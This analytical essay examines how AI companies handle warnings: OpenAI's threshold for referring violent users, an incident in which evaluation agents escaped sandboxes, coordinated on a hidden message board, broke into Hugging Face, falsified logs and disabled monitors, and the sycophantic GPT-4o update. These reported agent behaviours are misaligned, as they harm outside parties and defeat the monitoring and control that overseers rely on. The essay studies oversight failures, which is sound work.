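### How threat assessors would judge the same evidence

Behavioural threat assessment is a way of judging whether a person is moving towards violence. A team with mental health and police expertise gathers information from several sources and decides how to intervene. The team looks for warning behaviours that build up over time, such as fixation on violence or a grievance, and "leakage", in which a person lets slip a wish to harm themselves or others. Andrea Ringrose, a practitioner in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that chatbots produce "facilitated fixation", because a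 vulnerable person can find validation and research an attack in the same place.

On this approach, a missing date does not settle the matter, and the team would also ask what else was happening in Van Rootselaar's life. She had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospitalisation, and she had left school several years earlier. Police had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on drugs. They had also once confiscated guns from the house and later returned them, though she did not use those guns in the attack. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) adds that she had apparently built a game simulating a mall shooting on Roblox, an online platform popular with children.

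OpenAI had the conversations and the police had records of the fire and the guns, but neither necessarily knew what the other knew. A threshold based only on what a user types will therefore undervalue a referral, because part of the benefit comes from combining the messages with records the company can't see. OpenAI might have done better to ask whether someone with access to those records would want to read the conversations.

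This criticism of the rule is persuasive, but it is weak evidence for the alternative. Mother Jones spoke to five leaders in threat assessment, most of them anonymously, and they were describing their own profession. The article contains no figures on how many attackers such teams identify in time or how many harmless people they investigate. Warning behaviours are also easier to recognise after an attack, and many people who are suicidal or preoccupied with guns never hurt anyone else.

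It is also unclear whether a referral would have saved the victims, because that depended on how police responded. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit, quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, that "one telephone call" to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy. Eight months was enough time to intervene, and the messages would have given police a new reason to look at her. But police already knew about several warning signs and had returned the guns.

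### Ten cases, including one in Tennessee and one in Texas

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's investigators pushed for more referrals at a meeting with staff from operations, product policy and legal. Mint, summarising a later Journal investigation, reports that the group used about ten cases to decide the referral criteria. OpenAI was then making roughly 15 to 30 referrals a year. The legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing views Altman had expressed inside the company.

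Fifteen to thirty referrals is very few for a service of this size. Mother Jones puts ChatGPT's users at more than 800 million, so 30 referrals a year would be about one for every 27 million users.

One case at the meeting concerned a Tennessee high school pupil whose chats looked like preparation for a school shooting. OpenAI had reported the pupil to law enforcement. Staff also debated a Texas teenager who, after school, asked ChatGPT to role-play shooting his teachers and classmates in sessions that lasted for hours. He uploaded a map of his school, pictures of himself holding a gun, and photographs of students he wanted to imagine killing. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and the employees who spoke to the Journal knew of no violence by him since.

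The difference seems to be that the Tennessee student appeared to be planning and the Texan presented his messages as fantasy, although Mint does not give OpenAI's reasons. If so, the company relied heavily on how the user framed the conversation. The Texas case involved a real school, what looked like a real gun and pictures of real people. A threat assessor might treat hours of rehearsal with those materials as a warning behaviour, whatever the user called it. But people imagine terrible things without intending to act on them, and a teenager who only wanted to shock a chatbot could have produced the same transcript.

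The absence of violence does not show that OpenAI was right about Texas. If teenagers who behaved this way had a 5% chance of carrying out an attack, leaving them alone would look correct 19 times out of 20. But if missing an attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a referral becomes worthwhile once the chance reaches 1%.

### The case for keeping the police out

People tell chatbots things that they don't tell their families or doctors. If they learn that confiding a violent thought may lead to a police visit, some will stop doing it. They may keep the thought to themselves or move to a service with less monitoring. The company then gets no warning and has no chance to tell the user about a crisis line or talk them down. A lower threshold for referral could therefore make the most worrying users harder to find. OpenAI accepted a related argument about suicide when its August 2025 policy,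 quoted by Mother Jones, ruled out referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms" and that police have often responded badly to reports. A referral to police can therefore harm an innocent person, and even a justified referral may not prevent an attack. The people most exposed to mistakes are likely to include teenagers, writers of violent fiction, and people with mental illness, for whom an unexpected visit from armed officers can be dangerous.

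Referrals also avoid the review by a judge that is required when police seek a warrant for someone's messages. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, plus 28 emergency requests. In the third quarter, OpenAI made over 200 referrals of its own. The company may now be volunteering users' messages to police more often than police ask for them, although the periods differ and a referral may include only part of a conversation.

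Rijo describes a farmer in Brazil whom police accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI supplied only the man's own messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had suggested or encouraged any of what he wrote, so the referral may have saved the child's life or may have led to a man being jailed on incomplete evidence.

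These arguments are stronger against sending officers to someone's home on thin evidence than against asking a trained assessor to look at a case. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the user had also already lost some privacy, because about a dozen employees had discussed the posts. German himself argues that, despite the privacy concerns, the companies should be liable if their products encourage people to do harm.

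Warning the family is less intrusive than calling the police. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teen's account over violence. But these alerts can't replace a police referral, because relatives may be the people in danger. Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother before she went to the school.

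### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter of 26 February 2026 set out several changes at OpenAI. Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. The company can now find a risk of imminent violence even if a user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds in its automated systems. O'Leary wrote that, under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to police if the company discovered it today.

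That last claim is hard to assess because she did not disclose how many other closed cases the new rule would have sent to the police.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", but did not say when the looser version took effect. If it was in force before 10 February, Van Rootselaar's account would have met OpenAI's criteria while she was still alive and planning. The company could have found her by applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence. O'Leary did not promise in her letter that OpenAI would do such checks in future. When a company lowers a threshold, the cases it closed under the old one are an obvious place to look for misses.

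By April, OpenAI had described the process more fully in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff read the messages in context, including any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, act on a policy violation or send the case for more detailed review. A small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which uses "structured criteria" to assess the level of risk. The post does not list those criteria.

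The post still uses the words "imminent and credible". OpenAI has therefore loosened the evidence it needs to find a threat imminent but kept the requirement, and a reviewer who reads "imminent" strictly could still exclude someone whose attack is eight months away. OpenAI is now firmer about what it does when a case meets the threshold. In August 2025 the company wrote that it "may" refer a case involving an imminent threat, whereas in April 2026 it wrote that it notifies law enforcement when a conversation indicates such a risk. The new wording leaves less room to decide that a case meets the threshold and still not report it.

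### Why 200 referrals do not show better detection

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals between July and September. At that rate it would make more than 800 a year, compared with the 15 to 30 in the Journal's account.

The two figures are not a proper before-and-after comparison. The older one comes from unnamed employees and the newer one from a company post, and nobody has shown that they count the same things. Publicity about Tumbler Ridge could also have made reviewers more cautious.

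Even a comparable increase in referrals would not show that OpenAI had become better at finding dangerous people. It deliberately loosened its criteria, which would produce more referrals even if its reviewers were no better at telling a threat from a fantasy. Two companies could each refer 200 users and each have 10 users who would attack someone without intervention, yet one might refer 9 of those 10 and the other only 1.

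OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". As Rijo points out, OpenAI supported this claim with links to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in Florida. It did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to, or how many concerned a threat to a specific person. Arrests would be an imperfect measure, since police can arrest a harmless person or prevent an attack by getting someone into treatment instead.

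To learn whether detection had improved, outsiders would need the number of referrals in earlier quarters, counted in the same way. They would also need to know what police found in each case, how many referrals proved unnecessary, and how many users the company reviewed and left alone. The most important figure would be the number of attacks by people whose accounts the company had flagged but not referred. Even that count would omit some dangerous users. Mother Jones reports that the terms of corporate ChatGPT plans, which cover more than 9 million users, largely prevent OpenAI from seeing those users' conversations.

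OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The report will include "relevant data", but OpenAI will choose which data are relevant and has not committed to publishing any particular figures.

### Courts and regulators

Families of the victims, survivors, the school district and the government of British Columbia have brought 41 lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in California. In November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss them. According to Infobae, the company's lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that OpenAI had no duty to alert the police. One plaintiff had relied on the duty of California psychotherapists to protect people from dangerous patients, and the lawyers replied that OpenAI, Altman and ChatGPT are not licensed psychotherapists.

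If the court finds a duty to warn, companies would face more liability for failing to refer a dangerous user, so they would probably refer more people, some of them on very little evidence. If it finds no duty, companies will continue to set the threshold themselves unless legislators intervene.

The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, has so far ruled on a narrower question. On 3 December 2026 she rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the conversations secret (Infobae, *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT*, 2026). She allowed the parties to hide practical instructions for making weapons and one person's name, and ordered them to file the rest of the unredacted complaints publicly by 8 December. Releasing the June 2025 messages would let outside experts judge how close the case came to the threshold.

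British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June 2026 and ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September. OpenAI has challenged that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The investigation is about how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies and whether those replies could influence behaviour, so it may not settle whether OpenAI should have called the police.

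The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could face criminal liability. Her party then lost power. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) reports that in November she called on the incoming premier to confirm that his government would continue both the lawsuit and the push for new criminal law.

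### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic has also referred users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) collects news reports of two cases. In one, on a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. Anthropic notified San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a reporter that he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested him.

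Six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human team read them, and Anthropic reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

Both users named a target and claimed to have a weapon, but neither is reported to have given a date, so Anthropic appears willing to refer someone without evidence of timing. However, Brinsa found no published threshold that would explain either decision. The San Francisco case also took more than three days to reach the police, a long delay if the threat was real.

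The cases are a poor guide to Anthropic's general practice because of who was threatened. One user threatened the company's own chief executive, which gave Anthropic an unusually direct interest in reporting the threat. The other threatened a sheriff's office, so the police were themselves the target. A threat against pupils at a distant school, written as fiction and without a date, would be a harder test of Anthropic's threshold.

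## Connecting separate alerts: OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's reviewers could read the main evidence in one place. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, the evidence came in pieces over about six weeks, and staff dealt with each piece separately.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Some agents got out, found one another and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models.

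The two main accounts, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that 700 of those had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

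METR's investigation is much less useful for judging how OpenAI responded. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. Virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, after the early warnings. Nearly everything known about who saw those warnings comes from OpenAI, which failed to act on them. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR reports that it removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the text notes. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter criticised OpenAI for imposing these terms and called for the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

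### Three warnings before the attack

OpenAI says that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not name the team or say whether it had a rule for reporting such behavior or told anyone about it.

That same day, other agents found Hugging Face users' login tokens exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack, and it is unclear whether anyone noticed at the time. It was still a near miss, because agents were using strangers' credentials on the platform 46 days before others broke into it.

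On 27 June a cybersecurity tool flagged a port sweep (a search of a network for services that accept connections) inside OpenAI's research environment. On-call responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an internal software service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The responders advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain this advice or mention any rule the responders were applying.

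This quick grading of an alert is called on-call triage. Tracing the alert to its source may have made it seem less serious. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a responder who sees its agents behaving like hackers has an obvious innocent explanation. But the agents had assigned targets, which did not include OpenAI's own network. Asking whether the agents were staying within their task would have been more useful than asking whether they were part of a test.

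The responders also seem to have missed a more serious event from the previous evening, when agents gained administrator control of the software service and created two administrator accounts within 25 minutes. OpenAI's responders found an unauthorised account only on 5 July, about nine days after the agents had taken control.

Responders discovered the problem because sustained agent activity knocked the service offline late on 4 July. A monitoring alert followed on 5 July. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC and found signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running within five and a half hours. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

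The repair was quick, but the leaders responsible for it did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. On-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen agents using it in May. The July responders had preserved the old service's storage, so they probably had a copy of the messages. OpenAI does not say why the June finding did not reach these leaders, or whether anyone looked up earlier alerts before approving the restart.

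A shorter post from the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes the May observation but leaves out the 27 June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the alert, drawing on the technical report. On-call security responders knew about the message board before the outage, but someone who read only the post could conclude that one team knew and the responders did not. The technical report and the post also differ on blame. OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the post that they "should have".

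### From the restart to the recognition

METR reports that after the restart, OpenAI launched several large ExploitGym experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents. The first runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again about three hours later, and by the following afternoon they had a new message board.

The restart was therefore the last known decision that the earlier warnings could have changed. OpenAI's technical report mentions no alert between 6 and 19 July, although the company's network controls blocked at least one agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July. OpenAI could have restarted with a small batch of agents and waited a day before launching the rest. Agents got round the repair within hours, so a trial might have exposed the problem, but only if someone had been checking for internet access. OpenAI was not running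 its monitors for agents' reasoning on these evaluations.

OpenAI's agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

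OpenAI discovered its role because agents also attacked its own systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual credential use on an internal service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator access to a research cluster. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, points out that this later attack "gave the whole game away" and that METR's investigation did not cover it.

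On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, in which Willison summarises what OpenAI told the Black Hat security conference. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's internal service in its own evidence.

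OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the explanation, much as OpenAI and the police had each known different things about Van Rootselaar. The two companies might have combined what they knew on 17 July if OpenAI had also asked whether its own agents could be responsible. It had reason to ask, because Hugging Face had attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents, and OpenAI's agents had taken over an internal service less than two weeks earlier.

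The table counts the days from each signal to the first theft of Hugging Face data on 11 July and to OpenAI's recognition on 20 July. For the May observation, it counts from 26 May.

| Signal | Days before the breach | Days before recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Team sees message board and internet access, late May | 46 | 55 |
| On-call staff trace port sweep to agents, 27 June | 14 | 23 |
| Responders open a security incident, 5 July | 6 | 15 |
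| Hugging Face discloses the attack, 16 July | After the breach | 4 |
| Tool flags unusual use of credentials, 19 July | After the breach | 1 |

### Why the warnings did not stop the evaluations

OpenAI may have had a threshold for stopping an evaluation but set it too high. The decision of 27 June suggests this, because responders knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network but let them continue. Staff did have some limit in practice, since they took a service offline on 5 July after an administrator-level compromise. Neither OpenAI nor METR states how much evidence either decision required, so the June responders could have been applying a strict rule or using their own judgment.

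The threshold for investigating further may have mattered as much as the threshold for stopping. The unauthorised administrator accounts already existed when the June alert arrived. If the responders had investigated further and found them, they would have had the same kind of evidence that led OpenAI to shut the service down eight days later.

OpenAI's action plan is better evidence that no clear threshold covered this behaviour. In it, OpenAI promises to "establish" escalation triggers for agents that try to get round boundaries or coordinate without permission, and to clarify who can pause an evaluation and who can approve restarting one. OpenAI would have had less need to establish these triggers if it had already had working ones.

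OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and had told the Future of Life Institute that it had escalation thresholds. Since it has not published the thresholds, outsiders can't check whether they applied. OpenAI writes that agents' behaviour does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident. The existing rules therefore probably left out unauthorised cooperation between agents or covered it only vaguely.

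The most forgiving explanation is that staff handled each alert correctly as an infrastructure fault, but nobody was responsible for connecting the alerts. This fits the response to the outage fairly well. When a service failed, engineers found a flaw, blocked it and restored the service. Their leaders lacked information that other staff had.

A failure to connect separate alerts doesn't explain the June decision. The responders had already connected a security alert, an evaluation and a message board, and they judged the combination acceptable. The July leaders knew that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, which was a good reason to delay the restart whether or not they had heard of the message board.

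Still, an invented example shows how much a company can underestimate a risk by keeping alerts apart. Suppose the odds are 1 to 1,000 that agents are cooperating to escape, and that each of three independent alerts is 20 times as likely if they are as if they aren't. The probability of an escape attempt is then about 2% given one alert, 29% given two, and 89% given all three. If the company's threshold for stopping is 10%, three teams that each see one alert would all be right to continue, even though the company should stop based on all three alerts. Real alerts often share a cause, so combining them would usually raise the probability by less.

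The evidence best supports a mixture of these explanations. OpenAI seems to have had no clear rule for agents that cooperated without permission, and no reliable way to bring earlier findings into later decisions. The June decision also looks like a mistake given the facts the responders already had, although they may have had reasons that OpenAI has not published. It is less certain that stopping the run in June would have prevented the attack. OpenAI did halt its cyber evaluations in July, then restarted them with another flaw that it hadn't found.

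### OpenAI's claim that it would now catch the attack

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring examines a model's tool use and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested the claim by replaying the recorded activity. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

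This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. In one passage that OpenAI quoted, an agent attacking Hugging Face reasoned that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" and then considered its goal. A monitor that reads such text should be able to flag it.

The replayed alert may have come late on the evening of 9 July, thirty hours before the first theft of data. That would be almost two days after agents first reached the internet, just after midnight on 8 July, and more than a day after they rebuilt the message board. OpenAI wrote that the system would have caught "the initial relevant activity", but agents had been doing similar things since May.

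Thirty hours would still have been plenty of time to stop the evaluation. But OpenAI's responders had an accurate alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue. The replay tested whether the software would detect the attack, but it could not test how people would have responded.

It is also a retrospective test that the company ran on itself. During its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitors' detection of the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. It does not make clear whether the monitor used in the replay included those improvements. If it did, the monitor had an advantage it would not have against a new kind of attack. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the replay, which matters because a monitor that flagged every agent would have caught this attack too.

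METR did not check the claim, because safeguards were outside its scope, but it did find that agents had falsified part of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It found only small, obvious tests of this technique, and the agents' preparations remained visible. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders or monitors. The two organisations may be describing different logs, but if they mean the same ones, a monitor could be reading a false record.

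A fairer test would fix the monitor's design in advance and try it on a mix of harmless runs and incidents that were not used to improve it. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* describes one possible case. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal, and the company found out on 11 August, 54 days later. An outside group could replay that case, measure the delay and count the false alarms.

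### The plan for alerting and stopping

The most specific new rule in OpenAI's action plan covers the most severe alerts, which page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also wants less severe warnings to reach security and research staff within 30 minutes, but the published plan doesn't include an automatic pause for them.

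In June the evaluation continued because responders did not think they needed to stop it. Under the new rule, they pause if they are unsure. This amounts to a very low threshold, which makes sense when a pause loses some computing time and missing an incident could mean an attack on another company.

The new rule might have stopped the June run, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real and couldn't have dismissed the alert as a false positive. But the rule as published applies to alerts from the monitors that read agents' reasoning, and the June alert came from a separate cybersecurity tool. OpenAI plans a wider set of severity levels that will cover security signals, and a protocol for concerns that employees raise. It has not published the levels, so outsiders can't tell how OpenAI would now grade a port sweep or a sighting of a message board.

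Some of the plan was in force by the end of August. OpenAI required reasoning monitors on all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) that involved tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more capable Astra-class models, it extended the requirement to all other tool use. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks.

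OpenAI's ways of stopping agents were less advanced. It was still developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by type of agent or task. It was also working on a system that would end an evaluation if the people it paged did not respond. Its eventual goal was fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

OpenAI intends to centralise its response and specify which teams must take part, which should help them share information. But the published plan does not require responders to search for related alerts before closing a new one or approving a restart. It also has no trigger that counts related events together. A leader who fully followed the plan in July could still approve a restart without learning what on-call staff had found in June.

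### How the new system performed in September

An early test of these changes came on 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot service. The run continued for about two and a half hours, even though a monitor had flagged it within 15 minutes. If the alert belonged to the most severe class, the 30-minute rule should have led to a pause about 45 minutes after the agent got out. OpenAI lists violations of a critical security boundary as an example of that class, and this case seems to fit.

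Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, citing Fortune, reports that an automatic mechanism for stopping the training failed and that engineers had to end it by hand. The failure explains why a person had to intervene, but not why the intervention took so long once someone was reading the alert.

OpenAI then looked for similar cases and, according to Mediafax, found other agents that had reached outside services. Its monitoring had not assigned all of these cases the expected severity. Some alerts had also been misinterpreted. When an agent failed to get the information it sought, this was taken as a sign that it had not got out of the sandbox, even though its requests had reached outside services.

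Grading a near miss by what the agent found is a poor method, because an agent that crosses the boundary and finds nothing useful has exposed the same vulnerability as one that steals a password, and another agent may exploit it more successfully. The severity of these alerts should depend on whether an agent crossed the boundary.

After the September incident, OpenAI added two independent blocks on the route the agent had used and began revising its procedures for stopping a run. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. In October, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026) reported a more basic problem for a plan that depends on monitoring. If agents can switch off a monitor, responders may mistake the lack of alerts for good behaviour, so they need a separate alarm for when the monitor stops working.

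## When leaders decide against a warning

The right person can receive a warning in time and still decide against acting on it. Leaders at AI companies have done this when good test results seemed to outweigh the warning and, reportedly, when acting on it might have delayed a release. A company can also rewrite the rule that would have required its leaders to act, which leaves the next employee who raises a concern with no commitment to cite.

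### GPT-4o: good scores and uneasy testers

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong with the model's behaviour. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

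A longer post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update passed review. OpenAI had scored the model on fixed sets of questions and run its usual safety tests. It had also run an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. Experienced staff had talked to the model in sessions they call "vibe checks".

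The scores generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update because users had reacted well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

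Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. The newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic, noting that odd models are common during development, that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one, and that a tester may start to doubt her own judgment. OpenAI also had perhaps hundreds of other signals to consider.

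But those signals were less independent than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and used the same kind of ratings to judge A/B tests. If the model had learned to win approval through flattery, the flattery would also improve its test results. Testing it on more users would have made the company more confident but no more likely to find the problem.

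OpenAI's A/B tests mostly couldn't detect the problem its testers had warned about, so the good results were weak evidence against the warning. Suppose the testers' unease implies a 10% chance that an update has a serious fault. If faulty updates are as likely as sound ones to please users, a good A/B result leaves that chance at 10%. If 90% of sound updates would pass the test but only 20% of faulty ones would, a pass cuts the chance to about 2%. So before leaders let good results outweigh a warning, they should ask whether the test could have detected the problem in question.

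A week's delay for more testing would also have done little harm, since this was a routine update that OpenAI had expected to be fairly subtle. On the other hand, OpenAI could withdraw the update within days, which limited the damage from a mistake, but a few days is long enough for a chatbot to encourage some users to do something they can't undo.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treating problems in areas such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its deception and hallucination tests more to track progress than to block launches. It also promised to block launches on the basis of qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", to add sycophancy tests, and to consider an extra phase of testing with volunteers.

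This rule would have given the testers in April something to cite. But it has no clear threshold, because OpenAI did not state how many testers must object, how strongly, or who may overrule them. If testers find something odd about most models, leaders will sometimes have to overrule them, and the rule doesn't help leaders decide when.

### Two employees' emails and a release date

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to an autumn 2026 New York Times investigation, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols in response.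 They also said colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company dismissed these or acted on them too slowly.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the newspaper that the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He accepted "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some development. In his quoted remarks, he did not address what the executives told the two employees.

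The employees are anonymous because they weren't authorised to speak, so readers can't judge what they knew or whether they had other grievances. The reporters saw messages in which the employees set out their worries, but they may have relied on the employees' description of the executives' replies, and they don't name those executives. The Times is also suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which it disclosed in the story. Stories like this are a skewed sample, because journalists look for ignored warnings after a disaster and rarely write about warnings that executives correctly dismissed.

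OpenAI's own statements support the substance of the warning. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company accepted that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It added in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, judging by later testing, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, OpenAI already had the protection it needed but had not applied it to the tests. Nobody has published the emails, so it isn't known whether the employees asked for exactly that.

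More monitoring would have required more computing. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors, which can delay a team with a release date before anything has gone wrong. But an incident can cause a much longer delay. After the intrusion, OpenAI paused some of its most important training for two weeks and held other runs back for longer.

A deadline can be a reason to act on a warning. Suppose extra monitoring would delay a release by three days and an incident would delay it by 30. A company that cared only about its schedule should add the monitoring if it had more than a 10% chance of preventing an incident. If the company also considered harm to other companies, that figure would be lower.

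### The Challenger launch

Managers have also overruled much better documented warnings. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal properly. The forecast was below freezing, and the engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at 53°F (12°C) or above, because that was the lowest joint temperature on any previous shuttle flight.

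Managers at the NASA centre responsible for the boosters challenged this. NASA had no launch limit for joint temperature, and one manager, Lawrence Mulloy, objected to Thiokol proposing one on the eve of a launch. The evidence also looked inconsistent, because hot gas had leaked past the O-rings on both the coldest flight and one at 75°F (24°C). Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion. One of them told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to recommend the launch, although their engineers still opposed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

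NASA normally expected a contractor to show that its equipment was safe to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that he and his colleagues had to prove instead that it was unsafe. The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. No shuttle had flown with its joints near freezing, so nobody could prove that a launch was safe or that it was unsafe. Under the normal rule, that uncertainty would have stopped the launch.

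The engineers had better evidence than they presented. Their analysis left out the flights without O-ring damage. When the commission included those flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. Someone with more time might have made that comparison before the launch, but a rule is poorly designed if it depends on a tired engineer finding the right analysis overnight.

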